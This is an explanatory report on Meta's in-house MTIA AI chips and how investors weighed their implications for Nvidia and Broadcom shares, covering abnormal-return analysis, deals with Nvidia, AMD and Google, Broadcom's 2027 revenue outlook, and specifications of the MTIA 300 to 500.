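# Investor reaction to Meta's MTIA chips: what they meant for Nvidia and Broadcom shares

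## How Meta, Nvidia and Broadcom are linked through AI chips

Meta Platforms, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, designs some of the AI chips used in its data centres. It develops these chips, called the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), with Broadcom, a semiconductor and software company. Meta also buys large numbers of chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI hardware. On 11 March 2026 Meta announced four new generations of MTIA, and investors began to debate what they meant for Nvidia and Broadcom shares. If Meta can run more of its AI on its own chips, Nvidia may sell it less and Broadcom may earn more. The size of each effect depends on what the chips are for and on what each company earns when Meta installs one. The effect on share prices also depends on how much investors already knew.

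### What the chips compute

AI models need two kinds of computing, training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output is good enough. Inference is the computing a finished model does each time it answers a request. A company trains any given model a limited number of times but runs inference for every request, so the cost of inference grows with use.

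For years, Meta used most of its inference for ranking and recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements a user sees, rather than for chatbots. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in February 2023 that practically all of the company's AI capacity went to advertisements, feeds and short videos, according to Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining MTIA*, describes the advertising side as a funnel. A retrieval stage cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, and ranking models then score the remaining ads for the likelihood of a click or a sale. Both stages run on every page load, under tight time limits.

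Recommendation models and chatbots put different demands on a chip's memory. A recommendation model mainly needs room to store the enormous lookup tables that turn users and items into numbers. A large language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read a large share of the model's parameters from memory, so the processor often has to wait. Chip designers therefore put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) ranks HBM bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read this memory, as the most important factor in generative AI inference.

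### Who buys what from whom

Nvidia sells graphics processing units, or GPUs, to a wide range of customers, though US export rules restrict sales to some countries. GPUs were first made for video games, and they suit AI because they do many calculations at once. The *Business* section of Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 lists cloud providers, AI developers, ordinary businesses and public bodies among its customers. Nvidia typically sells them more than a chip, and its products include whole racks of GPUs with processors, networking and software. It sells some of these racks through server makers and distributors. More than 7.5 million developers use its programming tools, mainly a platform called CUDA. Buyers can use the same machines for both training and inference. Nvidia spreads the cost of each design over all its customers.

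Broadcom's business with Meta starts instead from one customer's needs. Broadcom calls an AI chip designed for a single customer's workloads a custom accelerator, or XPU; the wider industry also calls it an ASIC, for application-specific integrated circuit. The customer decides what the chip should be good at and pays Broadcom to help turn that design into a chip that can be manufactured. Much of the difficulty lies in the parts around the calculating core. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, mentions serializer/deserializer circuits (SerDes), which carry data on and off the chip at very high speed, the integration of HBM, and the advanced packaging that joins several pieces of silicon into one unit. Broadcom also sells the Ethernet switches that connect thousands of these chips, so it can earn money on both the accelerator and the network.

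Nvidia's AI business is much larger than Broadcom's. In December 2025 Broadcom (2025) forecast $8.2 billion of AI chip revenue, from custom accelerators and switches, for the quarter then under way. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July 2026, out of total revenue of $96.2 billion. Even allowing for the half-year between those figures, an extra $1 billion of spending by Meta would be far more noticeable in Broadcom's revenue than in Nvidia's.

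Broadcom is also more exposed than Nvidia to the decisions of a few buyers. In December 2025 it had just reached its fifth XPU customer, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. Other companies can't use a chip designed for Meta, so if Meta cancelled one, Broadcom could not sell the stock elsewhere, whereas Nvidia could find another buyer for its GPUs. Customers can also learn to do more of the work themselves. Broadcom said in its annual report that it expected more competition as new companies, "including some of our customers", entered its markets.

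Nvidia and Broadcom don't make most of their own chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures for both, though Nvidia also uses Samsung, and Broadcom makes some specialised parts in its own factories. If Meta switched from GPUs to MTIA, its spending would therefore shift from Nvidia to Broadcom, but it would still depend largely on TSMC.

Meta buys from both Nvidia and Broadcom, and it does not sell MTIA chips. Google and Amazon let outside customers use their in-house accelerators through their cloud services, but Meta keeps MTIA for its own workloads, as TechSpot points out. The direct threat to Nvidia is therefore limited, because Meta is the only customer it can lose to MTIA. MTIA also threatens Nvidia indirectly, because a buyer with an alternative can push for a better price. Edward Wilford of the consultancy Omdia called Meta's chips a bargaining tool in an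 interview for *Meta and Google announce new in-house AI chips* (Sloan, 2024).

Outsiders cannot easily look up how much Meta spends with Nvidia. Nvidia counts server makers and distributors as direct customers, even when the machines are for someone else. Three direct customers accounted for 30%, 18% and 16% of the money Nvidia was owed on 26 April 2026, but its filing does not name them. Meta's tie to Broadcom was closer and more visible because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, joined Meta's board in 2024.

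Orders on this scale are often measured in gigawatts, the electrical power that the installed systems will draw. For example, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, is due to gain access to about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's custom chips from 2027. The unit is convenient because power is often what limits a data centre, but the number of chips per gigawatt varies widely. The first MTIA had a power rating of 25 watts, while the MTIA 300, in production by March 2026, draws 800. A gigawatt could power 40 million of the early chips or 1.25 million of the later ones, and fewer in practice, because servers, switches and cooling need power too. To estimate revenue, analysts multiply gigawatts by a supplier's content per gigawatt, the sum it earns for each gigawatt its customer installs, so any error in that figure also affects the forecast.

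### MTIA before 2026

Meta's first attempt to use its own AI chip at scale failed. Until 2022 the company ran most of its AI on general-purpose central processing units, and had begun to add an inference chip of its own design. Reuters, citing an internal memo and 12 people familiar with the events, reported that by 2021 this combination was slower and less efficient than GPUs. The chip was also less flexible in the kinds of models it could run. Meta dropped a large rollout planned for 2022 and, according to one of those people, ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs the same year. The new machines needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the networking capacity, so Meta had to redesign its data centres. Meta would not comment on whether it had abandoned the chip, and Reuters did not name it, so its exact relation to MTIA is unclear.

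In May 2023 Meta presented the first MTIA, a chip for recommendation models designed in 2020. Meta's *MTIA v1* (2023) compares it with a GPU and an Intel accelerator on five recommendation models. Meta found its chip more efficient on the simple and moderately complex models, but the GPU did about twice as much work per watt on the most complex one. Meta introduced a second version in April 2024, reporting that it performed three times as well as the first across four models and could also handle complex models (Meta, 2024). Although MTIA's full name includes the word "training", both chips were mainly for inference, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta details five-nanometer MTIA chip for accelerating AI inference workloads* (2024) noted. Meta described the second chip as complementary to GPUs, and by December 2024 Meta's ad retrieval engine ran on both Nvidia hardware and MTIA. By March 2025 Meta had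 begun testing its first training chip, according to Rijo's account of a Reuters report.

Accounts differ on how much computing Meta's MTIA chips did. In March 2026 Meta wrote that hundreds of thousands of them were at work on posts and advertisements. XPU.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development*, an analyst's commentary, describes the first chip as only a development vehicle and the second as having had limited deployment. The small size of the early chips helps reconcile these accounts. XPU.pub also reports that in Meta's own tests, 24 second-generation chips performed about as well as a server with eight GPUs, at lower cost. At that ratio, 300,000 of them would do the recommendation work of about 100,000 GPUs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the company was on track to own 350,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024. On those rough numbers, MTIA was already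 saving Meta money on one large job but had not replaced Nvidia as the main source of its AI computing.

### Why a share moves on surprise

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in the years ahead. If they expect a piece of news, they have already traded on it by the time it is announced, so the announcement changes the price little. Prices move when news differs from what investors expected. A company's shares can fall after it reports record profits if investors expected even more.

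Technology companies had introduced their in-house chips gradually and publicly. When Meta presented the second MTIA in April 2024, Brian Colello, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Sloan that it was "not surprising". He thought the main question for Nvidia's value was how well the big technology companies would carry out such plans over the next few years. By March 2026 investors had known about MTIA for almost three years, and a week before the announcement Tan had told them that Meta's chip plans were "alive and well". Another MTIA chip was therefore unlikely to surprise anyone on 11 March, but the number of new chips, their specifications and the speed of the schedule still could.

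Shares also rise and fall with the market as a whole, and a fair test has to remove that part of the movement. The usual tool is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + βRm)

R is the share's return on the day, which is its percentage change in price plus any dividend. Rm is the return of the whole market, measured by a broad index such as the S&P 500. β (beta) measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. With a beta of 2, a 1% rise in the market usually goes with a 2% rise in the share. α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. Analysts estimate α and β from the months before the event, so that the event does not distort them. The bracket is the return expected from the market's move alone, and AR is the rest of the share's return.

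For example, a hypothetical share has an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.5. On the day of an announcement, the market falls by 1% and the share by 2%. The expected return is 0.05% + 1.5 × (−1%), or −1.45%, and the abnormal return is −2% − (−1.45%), or −0.55%. The market therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the share's fall that day.

Even the remaining 0.55% may be noise. If this share's abnormal return often swings by two percentage points on days without news, a half-point move is well within the normal range. The formula also removes only the broad market's movement, so the abnormal return still includes the effects of a fall across all chip companies or other news about the same company that day. An analyst has to rule these out separately. A one-day figure also misses any earlier reaction. If investors had learned of Meta's plans from Tan's remarks on the earnings call, part of the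 effect on Broadcom's shares would have occurred on the day of the call.

### Two fiscal calendars

Nvidia's and Broadcom's later results are a slower test of what investors believed in March 2026, but neither company reports by calendar year. Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so its fiscal 2027 starts almost a month into calendar 2026 and covers most of that year. Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October, so its fiscal 2026 runs about two months ahead of the calendar year.

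| | Nvidia | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 3 November 2025 to 1 November 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027 | 26 January 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 2 November 2026 to 31 October 2027 |
| Quarter containing 11 March 2026 | First quarter of fiscal 2027 | Second quarter of fiscal 2026 |

A forecast for "fiscal 2027" covers mostly different periods at Nvidia and Broadcom, whose fiscal years overlap only from November 2026 to January 2027.

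## Doubts about Meta's chips and Broadcom's answer, November 2025 to 5 March 2026

In the fifteen weeks before Meta announced its new chips, investors learned that it was buying, or might buy, AI chips from three outside suppliers, and read that it had cancelled a chip of its own. Most of this news suggested that MTIA would matter less than investors had thought. Broadcom's chief executive contradicted that view on 4 March 2026.

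### Talks with Google, November 2025

On Monday 24 November 2025 the news site The Information reported that Meta was in talks to spend billions of dollars on tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Meta would put them in its own data centres from 2027 and might rent others from Google Cloud as early as 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta in talks to spend billions on Google's chips, The Information reports* (2025). Until then Google had mainly rented out TPUs inside its own data centres, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia hit after report Meta may spend billions on Google AI chips*. If it sold them to Meta, Google would compete directly with Nvidia for equipment orders. Google had already agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs, and a large sale to Meta would make it harder to dismiss the Anthropic deal as an exception.

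Accounts of how far Nvidia's shares fell the next day range from 2.6% to about 7% because they refer to different times of day. The shares were down about 4% before the market opened, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), and 5.49% at 10:05 New York time, according to Briefing.com's running market commentary, *Stock Market Update* (2025). TMTPost's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Up to 7% on Report Signaling Google's Successful Comeback* reported a fall of 7.1% at the day's low. Nvidia recovered to close at $177.82, down 2.59%, according to that evening's *Stock Market Update*. TMTPost also gave a loss of $115 billion in market value, which matches the closing price; the loss at the day's low would have been around $315 billion.

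The closing figure understates the reaction, because the S&P 500 rose 0.9% that day. Assuming a beta of 1.5 and ignoring alpha, the market's rise alone would have lifted Nvidia by about 1.4%, which would put its abnormal return close to −4%. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, fell 4.15%, while Meta rose 3.78% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose 1.62%. An index of chip companies finished slightly higher, so the losses were confined to particular chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia replied in a public post that it was "a generation ahead of the industry".

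Google's TPUs were a wider threat to Nvidia than MTIA because Google could offer them to any of Nvidia's customers. Investors therefore had reason to cut Nvidia's valuation by more than Meta's order alone would justify. The news also surprised investors, who already knew about MTIA.

Broadcom's shares rose almost 1.9%. Broadcom would earn money on TPUs that Meta bought, just as it does on the ones Google uses itself. The report was less clearly good for Broadcom's own business with Meta. Meta would have less need of Google's chips if it expected its next in-house chips to arrive on time and in quantity. But it may have wanted more computing than any one supplier could deliver. The rise suggests that investors cared more that day about the extra TPU sales than about any harm to MTIA.

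### Meta's February orders from Nvidia and AMD

In January 2026 the analyst Jeff Pu questioned MTIA itself, noting that Meta appeared to be scaling back its own chip programme and turning to AMD rather than Google's TPUs (Çıtak, 2026, *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*). Two large agreements in February seemed to support his view.

Meta and Nvidia announced the first deal after the market closed on 17 February. It covered several years and "millions" of GPUs from two Nvidia generations, Blackwell and its successor Rubin. Two years earlier, Meta counted its Nvidia chips in the hundreds of thousands. The deal also included Nvidia's central processors and Ethernet switches. Meta (2026) wrote that the equipment would serve training, inference and its core business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned Meta's recommendation systems in the same announcement.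 Meta had built MTIA for those jobs, but the announcement does not mention it.

The commitment was looser than "millions" suggests. Kawa pointed out in *Nvidia enhances partnership with social media giant Meta* that the release contained no contractual obligation to buy. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said the companies had not yet put a dollar value or a timeline on the commitment. Oscar Hernandez Tejada, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote of "tens of billions of dollars" of spending on the new GPUs. Quinn Bolton of the investment bank Needham thought the news would help Nvidia's shares even though the value was unknown, because it showed the largest buyers were still willing to spend.

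Nvidia's shares rose 1.6% on 18 February, according to RTHK's *Nvidia leads the US stock market higher* (2026), while the S&P 500 rose 0.6%. Beating the market by one percentage point was a modest gain for such a large deal. Investors already knew that Meta was a big Nvidia customer, and nothing in the release obliged Meta to buy more than they expected.

Kawa listed Broadcom and AMD among the deal's losers, reasoning that a long agreement between Nvidia and one of its biggest customers left rivals less room to grow. Both shares slipped in after-hours trading. Broadcom's products also compete with the Ethernet switches that Meta agreed to take from Nvidia, so the deal affected its networking sales as well as its MTIA business. TheStreet Pro said the deal looked almost exclusive and called it something of a "mild disappointment" for Broadcom and AMD.

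The arrangement appeared exclusive for only a week. On 24 February AMD (2026) announced that Meta would install up to 6 gigawatts of its GPUs over several chip generations, with shipments for the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026. AMD's shares rose 8.8% that day, according to Fortune (2026), against 0.8% for the S&P 500. The reaction was far larger than Nvidia's. This was reasonable because AMD sells fewer AI chips, so an order of a given size adds proportionally more to its sales, and because the agreement specified the capacity in gigawatts and a start date.

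Ponsi (2026), in *Meta's Potential $100 Billion AMD Investment Is Letdown for Nvidia*, described the AMD deal as a disappointment for Nvidia, whose shares had moved sideways between $170 and $210 for six months. TheStreet Pro, which published the article, had carried the opposite reading about a week earlier, that Nvidia's gain was a disappointment for AMD. Meta's spending was growing quickly, with up to $135 billion of capital spending planned for 2026, so one supplier's order did not have to reduce another's, although both readings treat the total as fixed.

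AMD's agreement was still the more awkward of the two for Broadcom. Mark Zuckerberg said it would help Meta "deploy efficient inference compute", and inference was MTIA's main job. The first gigawatt would also use a version of AMD's MI450 chip adapted to Meta's workloads. A buyer wanting a custom chip would normally go to a company like Broadcom, but AMD was now offering some customization of a general-purpose GPU.

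Meta also had a financial reason to keep buying from AMD. AMD issued it a warrant, a right to buy shares on set terms, for up to 160 million AMD shares. The warrant takes effect in stages as Meta's purchases grow from one gigawatt to six, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain levels. At AMD's closing price of $203.68 on 26 February, all 160 million shares were worth about $33 billion, before subtracting whatever Meta must pay for them. The warrant works like a rebate that grows with the order, so when Meta compares the cost of a gigawatt of AMD chips with a gigawatt of MTIA, it will have to count the shares it would give up by choosing MTIA.

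AMD's release gives no total price. Çıtak put the agreement at more than $100 billion, and Ponsi at a potential $100 billion. Over six gigawatts, $100 billion is about $17 billion per gigawatt, a rough estimate from public figures of what one supplier could earn at Meta. Analysts soon needed a similar estimate for Broadcom.

### The cancelled training chip

At the end of February, The Information reported that Meta had scrapped its most advanced in-house training chip after running into design problems and was moving to a simpler version. Molla identifies the chip as Olympus in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip*. The Financial Times had already reported technical difficulties with Meta's next training chips, according to Çıtak, and Meta had dropped an inference chip in 2022. Chen concluded in *Meta reportedly scraps advanced in-house AI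 chip* that Meta would rely more on outside suppliers.

A cancelled Meta chip would trouble Broadcom's shareholders because the big revenue from a custom chip comes when the customer orders it in volume, and a design dropped before production never brings in those orders. Olympus also mattered for how large MTIA could become. Training the biggest AI models takes very large clusters of chips, and without a capable training chip of its own, Meta would have to fill those clusters with another company's. Because the report came days after the AMD agreement, it also raised the question of how much data-centre power would be left for MTIA. That power is scarce, and Meta can't use the same gigawatt for both AMD's GPUs and MTIA.

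There were good replies to each of these worries. The report concerned one training chip, and Çıtak links Broadcom to MTIA in general without saying whether Broadcom worked on Olympus. Meta was already using MTIA for inference, and the report did not say Meta would stop. Meta had also signed a deal to rent Google's TPUs for developing new models, and Broadcom supplies those too. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told a Morgan Stanley conference in early March that Meta still planned to design chips for training AI models "eventually", as Molla reported. That made Olympus look delayed, but the unknown length of the delay still made Broadcom's 2027 revenue harder to forecast.

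Broadcom's share price is little help in measuring the worry. The shares fell 3.19% on 26 February, the day before Çıtak's article, but Nvidia had published its quarterly results the previous evening. Nvidia fell 5.49% even though the results beat expectations. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) attributed this to doubts about whether the biggest buyers of AI equipment could keep spending so much. The chip index fell 3.2%, so Broadcom's drop that day can be explained without Olympus.

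Broadcom's shares then fell a little further, from a close of $321.70 on 26 February to $313.84 on 3 March. They lost 2.4% over those three trading days, while the S&P 500 fell 1.3%. Concern about Meta may account for some of the difference, but a gap of about one percentage point over three days can easily arise in a volatile chip share for no particular reason.

### Broadcom's results and Tan's reply

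Broadcom published its results for the quarter to 1 February after the market closed on 4 March. AI chip revenue was $8.4 billion, 106% more than a year earlier and slightly above the $8.2 billion the company had forecast in December. Broadcom (2026) expected $10.7 billion in the next quarter. It also announced that it would buy back up to $10 billion of its shares by the end of the year.

Investors had expected good results, so the comparison with analysts' forecasts matters more than the growth rate. The forecasts in this table come from SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom's AI chip business jumps 106%* (2026).

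| | Broadcom's figure | Analysts' forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $19.31 billion | $19.18 billion | +0.7% |
| First-quarter adjusted earnings per share | $2.05 | $2.03 | +1.0% |
| First-quarter chip revenue | $12.52 billion | $12.25 billion | +2.2% |
| First-quarter software revenue | $6.80 billion | $7.02 billion | −3.1% |
| Second-quarter revenue, company forecast | $22.0 billion | $20.56 billion | +7.0% |
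| Second-quarter chip revenue, company forecast | $14.8 billion | $13.06 billion | +13.3% |

The quarter just ended contained almost no surprise. The forecast for the next one did, and nearly all of it was in chips.

On the conference call that followed, Hock Tan said Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027. That would average at least $25 billion a quarter, about three times what the company had just reported. The figure covered "just chips", meaning custom accelerators, switch chips and the signal processors used in data links, and left out other equipment. Tan added that Broadcom had secured the supply it needed for 2026 to 2028, including advanced manufacturing capacity and HBM. Both were in short supply, so securing them made the forecast much more credible.

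Tan then went through Broadcom's customers one by one. CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* quotes him on Meta: "Contrary to recent analyst reports, Meta's custom accelerator MTIA road map is alive and ..." He added, "We are shipping now," and said of the next generation of chips that "we will scale to multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond".

Tan was well placed to know, having joined Meta's board in 2024. He also had every reason to reassure investors, since he ran the company selling the chips and was arguing on the same call that custom chips would in time displace GPUs. "Shipping now" referred to chips already in production, which the Olympus report had not cast doubt on. The "multiple gigawatts" referred to later chips, and he gave no figure for any single year. He clearly disagreed with analysts who thought the whole programme was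 stalling. But he did not deny in these remarks that Meta had cancelled a training chip, and everything he said could be true if it had.

Tan's most important news about Meta was the phrase "multiple gigawatts". Two gigawatts could power up to 2.5 million MTIA 300s, whereas Meta had so far deployed hundreds of thousands of much smaller chips. Tan was therefore describing a programme that would exceed all previous MTIA deployments, at a time when some analysts thought it was shrinking.

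Meta was one of several sources of growth that Tan described. He said Anthropic would use one gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 and more than three in 2027. OpenAI, Broadcom's sixth customer, would install more than one gigawatt of its first chip in 2027. Shipments to two customers he did not name would more than double, and Google's own demand would keep growing. On these figures, Meta ranked behind Anthropic and perhaps ahead of OpenAI.

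Near-term growth depended even less on Meta's accelerators. Tan said networking had made up a third of AI revenue in the first quarter and would make up 40% in the second. Networking revenue would therefore rise from about $2.8 billion to $4.3 billion, and other AI revenue, chiefly from custom accelerators for all customers, from $5.6 billion to $6.4 billion. Almost two thirds of the forecast increase would come from networking chips, which Broadcom also sells to data centres full of Nvidia's GPUs.

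### How much of the $100 billion was Meta's?

Tan had described Meta's orders in gigawatts, but investors needed a dollar figure. On the call, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research and brokerage firm Bernstein, presented a calculation to Tan. Rasgon took "multiple gigawatts" to mean at least two for Meta in 2027, counted eight or nine across all customers, and assumed that Broadcom earned about $20 billion per gigawatt.

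At $20 billion per gigawatt, eight gigawatts would bring in $160 billion and nine $180 billion, both far above Tan's $100 billion. Meta's two gigawatts alone would be worth $40 billion.

Tan answered that the total was close to 10 gigawatts, and that the dollars per gigawatt varied widely from one customer to another. The 10-gigawatt total made the mismatch larger, since at Rasgon's assumed $20 billion per gigawatt it would bring in $200 billion. Lower revenue per gigawatt from some customers would explain the mismatch. If 10 gigawatts bring in a little over $100 billion, Broadcom earns a little over $10 billion per gigawatt on average, about half of what Rasgon assumed.

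The average was probably much closer to $10 billion than to $20 billion. Tan said "in excess of" $100 billion, so the total could have been higher, but an executive who expected $200 billion would be unlikely to describe it that way.

The average is not enough to work out what Broadcom earns from Meta, because Tan had just said that customers differ. The next table shows Broadcom's revenue from Meta at several levels of content per gigawatt. As a check, the last column assumes that Broadcom earns exactly $100 billion from 10 gigawatts, two of them Meta's, and shows the average it would have to earn per gigawatt from the other eight.

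| Content per gigawatt at Meta | Meta revenue from 1 gigawatt | Meta revenue from 2 gigawatts | Meta revenue from 3 gigawatts | Average for the other 8 gigawatts, if Meta takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | $11.3 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | $10.0 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion | $45 billion | $8.8 billion |
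| $20 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion | $7.5 billion |

Rasgon's $40 billion for Meta is therefore possible only if Broadcom earns more than two and a half times as much per gigawatt from Meta as from its other customers. At the average rate, Meta's two gigawatts would bring in $20 billion.

Tan's $100 billion also includes sales of switch chips for data centres that run on GPUs, and these sales fall outside the XPU customers' ten gigawatts. If they made up a fifth of the total, for example, the ten gigawatts would bring in $80 billion, or $8 billion per gigawatt, and Meta's two would bring in $16 billion.

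AMD's figure of about $17 billion per gigawatt, from the same customer in the same season, is weak support for Rasgon's view because AMD's agreement covers more than chips. It includes server processors as well as GPUs, in a rack design that AMD and Meta developed together, whereas Tan was counting chips alone. Broadcom would therefore be expected to earn less per gigawatt than AMD. The $17 billion figure is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from dividing rough press estimates of the deal's value.

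The number of gigawatts is as uncertain as their price. Tan promised multiple gigawatts "in 2027 and beyond", which could mean one in 2027 and the rest later. Rasgon read this optimistically as at least two in 2027. If Meta installed only one that year, Broadcom would receive $10 billion at the average rate. Broadcom did revise the schedule in June. It may also be paid for chips some months before Meta has them running, so revenue and installed gigawatts may fall in different years.

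Based on Tan's comments on 4 March, a sensible estimate of Broadcom's 2027 revenue from Meta was about $20 billion, though anything from $10 billion to $40 billion was arguable. Even $10 billion is more than Broadcom earned from all its AI customers in the quarter it had just reported. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was more than double the highest estimate of $40 billion. These estimates do not cover how much of the revenue Broadcom would keep as profit, or the risk that Meta would move to customer-owned tooling and pay a partner only for manufacturing work.

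### Broadcom's shares on 5 March

Broadcom's shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading on the evening of the call. The next day they closed at $332.74, up 4.79%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for 5 March. The wider market fell because fighting involving Iran had pushed the oil price up by more than 8%. The S&P 500 lost 0.6% and the chip index 1.2%. With a beta of 1.5, and again leaving alpha aside, Broadcom's abnormal return would be about 5.7%, which is large enough to attribute to the company's own news.

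Broadcom had published a lot of news at once, including a share buyback and Tan's defence of the software business at a time when investors feared that AI would hurt software companies. On the afternoon before the results, *Stock Market Update* had said to watch the forecast and whether AI revenue could keep accelerating. The forecast beat analysts' expectations by 7%, and by 13% for chips. The next morning's *Stock Market Update* attributed the rise to the strong forecast, the prospect of $100 billion in AI chip revenue, and Broadcom's growing partnerships and more secure supply, and did not mention Meta.

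Minute-by-minute trading data would separate some of these causes. Broadcom issued its results before the call began at 5 p.m. New York time, so any movement between the release and the call must have come from the written figures. It would be much harder to separate Tan's remark about MTIA from the $100 billion outlook, because he gave both on the same call and any investor who believed the outlook had already accepted some figure for Meta within it.

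The forecast gives a rough upper limit on Meta's part of the 4.8% rise. If the whole rise came from the $100 billion outlook and Meta accounted for 20% of that outlook, its proportionate part would be about one percentage point. At Rasgon's figure of $40 billion, it would be about two. Meta's part could have been larger than its share of revenue, because investors had been told to worry about Meta and may have been relieved. But the next quarter's forecast was also a surprise and must have caused some of the rise, which lowers the estimate.

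The rise also looks smaller over a slightly longer period. Broadcom closed at $332.31 on 25 February, before Nvidia's results and the fall in chip shares that followed, and before Çıtak's article on the cancelled chip. Six trading days later, on 5 March, it closed only 43 cents higher, despite the $100 billion forecast and the firm denial that Meta's chips were in trouble. The S&P 500 fell 1.7% over the same period, so Broadcom did somewhat better than the market.

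## The four chips Meta announced on 11 March 2026, compared with Nvidia's

On 4 March Hock Tan promised "multiple gigawatts" of later MTIA chips without describing them. A week later Meta published specifications and dates for four chips, the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500. Only the MTIA 300 was in production. To judge the threat to Nvidia, investors had to compare these mostly unfinished chips with Rubin, a GPU generation Nvidia was not yet selling in volume.

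### Specifications and schedule

Meta gave each chip's computing speed in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of calculations per second. The speed depends on the number format. BF16 uses 16 bits for each number, FP8 and MX8 use eight, and MX4 uses four. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them at once and needs less memory to store them. The figures below come from the copy of Meta's table in The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*. The purposes and dates come from Meta's technical post.

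| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training ranking and recommendation models | General, including generative AI | Generative AI inference | Generative AI inference |
| Status in March 2026 | In production | Lab tests finished, not yet deployed | Mass deployment due in early 2027 | Mass deployment due in 2027 |
| Power (watts) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
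| HBM capacity (gigabytes) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
| HBM bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| MX4 compute (PFLOPS) | None | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| FP8/MX8 compute (PFLOPS) | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| BF16 compute (PFLOPS) | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Chips in one closely linked group | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Reports differed on whether Meta had started deploying the MTIA 400. The Decoder wrote that Meta was already rolling it out, while Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* said it was still in lab testing. Meta said it had finished testing the chip and was "on the path to deploying it".

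The MTIA 300 belongs to Meta's older line of work, recommendation models. The lookup tables in such a model can hold more than 99% of its parameters, so Meta has to spread them over hundreds of chips, which then exchange data constantly during training. In a GPU, the same circuits handle both this traffic and the calculations, and each job slows the other. Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) explained in *MTIA 300* that Meta had put the network connections inside the chip package and added 16 separate engines to handle the traffic. Handling traffic during large calculations then reduced calculating speed by less than 0.5%. This is a real advantage over GPUs for recommendation models, but it is little guide to how the chips compare on chatbots.

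Meta described the MTIA 400 as its first chip with raw performance to match leading commercial products. XPU.pub compared it with Blackwell, the Nvidia generation then on sale and soon to be replaced by Rubin, and found it ahead on memory bandwidth and on peak speed in both eight-bit and four-bit formats. The lead was modest, with four-bit peaks of 12 PFLOPS for the MTIA 400 and 10 for Blackwell. The Blackwell figure follows from Nvidia's claim that Rubin's 50 PFLOPS of four-bit inference was five times Blackwell's.

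Meta said it could also use the MTIA 450 and 500 to train generative models if needed. But it had designed both for inference first, so neither was a direct replacement for Olympus, the training chip it had reportedly cancelled.

### A new chip every six months

Meta said it could now release a chip about every six months, compared with the industry's usual one to two years. Getting a chip from first design to deployment usually takes two years or more, according to XPU.pub, so Meta has to work on several generations at once and reuse much of each in the next.

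The reuse starts with chiplets, small pieces of silicon that each do one job and sit together in a single package. The MTIA 300 has one chiplet for calculation and two for networking, surrounded by stacks of HBM. For the MTIA 400, Meta added a second compute chiplet and moved the connection to the host processor onto a separate chiplet, which makes five. The MTIA 450 gets revised compute chiplets and faster memory, according to heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027*. The MTIA 500 uses four smaller compute chiplets. Meta can therefore upgrade one part without changing the others, and it can use an expensive manufacturing process only where the benefit justifies the cost. In the MTIA 300, the compute chiplet uses a 3-nanometre process and the input/output silicon an older 5-nanometre one, as ServeTheHome's *Meta's MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026)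 reported from a later presentation.

The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also share a chassis, a rack and a network. (heise online said this of all four chips, but Meta did not include the MTIA 300.) If the MTIA 450 ran late, Meta could keep filling the same racks with MTIA 400s rather than leave a data centre empty. But a fault in the shared rack or network would affect all three chips. Replacing MTIA 400s with MTIA 500s would also require Meta to provide more power and cooling, because 72 MTIA 400s draw about 86 kilowatts and 72 MTIA 500s about 122, not counting anything else in the rack.

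The published dates were too vague to show whether Meta would keep the pace. The date for the MTIA 500, "2027", could mean a few months after the MTIA 450 or most of a year. News about production came later in 2026, starting with a Reuters report that production would begin in September, which Stanciuc (2026) relayed in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*.

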